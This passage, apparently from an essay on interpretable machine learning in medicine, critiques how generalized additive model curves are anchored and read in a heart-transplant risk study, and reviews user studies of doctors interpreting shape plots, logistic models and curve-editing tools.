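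These results are good evidence that the predictions carry over to new patients, but weaker evidence that the individual curves do. An AUC of 0.63 is not far above guessing, and many different sets of curves could do as well. The explainable boosting machine did as well without the pair term. A direct test would refit the curves on Scandinavian patients and compare the shapes.

Some of the paper's clinical conclusions also depend on where the curves are anchored. The paper says that donors over 30 carry an increased risk, which it takes as confirming a 1970s recommendation that the ideal donor is under 30. But the median donor in the training data was 30 years old, so any steadily rising curve anchored at the median would have been negative below 30 and positive above it. For one patient with a predicted risk of 5.6%, the paper lists a 35-year-old donor as the only factor that increased the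 risk, but with a reference donor of 40, the same donor would have lowered it.

The time a heart spends without blood supply raises a similar question. The paper says in one place that the risk begins to rise at three hours, rather than the four in an old clinical rule, and in another that the contribution becomes important after three and a half. The median time was 188 minutes, so the curve has to cross zero just after three hours. The crossing point is therefore not evidence for the bend in the curve, though the bend could still be real.

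In the pair term, coronary heart disease (*ischaemic cardiomyopathy*) appears protective in younger recipients, although doctors usually associate it with higher mortality. Lisboa and colleagues admit that this is hard to explain biologically, but suggest that younger patients may have had a defect in the coronary arteries that a new heart removes entirely. As a check, they give death rates of 11.7% for recipients aged 18 to 40 and 12.4% for those aged 60 to 70, against 12.3% overall. These figures hardly support the explanation, though it may be right. Even with 2,000 people in the younger group, the standard error of its rate would be about 0.7 percentage points, more than the difference from the overall rate.

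### Can doctors read and judge the curves?

In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (2020), Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues asked twelve doctors at a German university hospital to review part of an additive model of intensive-care deaths. The model used boosted trees rather than neural networks, but it produces the same kind of plots. The researchers picked four single-feature curves and four heat maps for pairs of features, and half of the eight plots contradicted medical knowledge.

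The doctors judged yes-or-no statements about the plots, such as whether the risk is lower at 35 breaths a minute than at 30. They were right 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and typically felt "certain" that they understood. But they disagreed about which plots contradicted medical knowledge and should be removed from the model, a judgement that a hospital needs if it relies on doctors to catch bad curves. Hegselmann and colleagues had expected low agreement because the question is very open to interpretation.

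Complicated shapes, weak effects and outlying values made the plots harder to read. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024), another user study, found that the number of kinks in a curve explained 86.4% of the variation in how mentally demanding people found it. This suggests that the smooth curves neural networks often produce are easier to read than the stepped curves of boosted trees, though they can be just as wrong.

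Even people who read every contribution correctly may misjudge the probability. In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues tested 36 participants and found that even skilled ones couldn't reliably work out the predictions of small logistic regressions from the coefficients. In the paper's example, Alice starts with a risk of 10% and Bob with 25%, and the same change adds 1.61 to both logits. Alice's risk rises to 36% and Bob's to 62.5%, so only Bob crosses the 50% threshold for high risk.

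Dervovic and colleagues propose replacing the S-shaped sigmoid with a straight line that stops at 0 and 1. The change then adds 31 percentage points for both people, and participants answered such questions much more accurately. In tests on financial data, the model lost only a little accuracy. But Alice's new risk is 41% instead of 36%, so the simpler explanation is exact only if the lender also deploys the simpler model.

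A curve can also summarise the data correctly even when doctors are right to call it implausible. Hegselmann and colleagues mention a well-known model in which a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia. The usual explanation is that hospitals treated asthma patients more intensively. The pattern was real, but using it to send asthma patients home would have been dangerous.

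*A Factored Generalized Additive Model for Clinical Decision Support* (2019) describes a similar problem in a model for the operating theatre, where a curve links large doses of phenylephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, to a lower risk of kidney injury. The paper warns that the drug itself is unlikely to protect the kidneys, but untreated low blood pressure is known to harm them. This matters because the paper proposes showing such curves to clinicians during surgery, when they might act on them.

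One response is to let doctors correct the model. *GAM Changer* (2021) is a tool for editing the curves of an additive model by hand. Its hypothetical example is a pneumonia model that predicts a lower risk for patients over 100 than for patients 20 years younger, and a sudden jump in risk between ages 86 and 87. The user can replace the jump with a straight line from 81 to 87. The edited curve still describes exactly what the model does, and it now matches what doctors expect. It is closer to the truth only if the doctors are right, which can only be checked with data on such patients.
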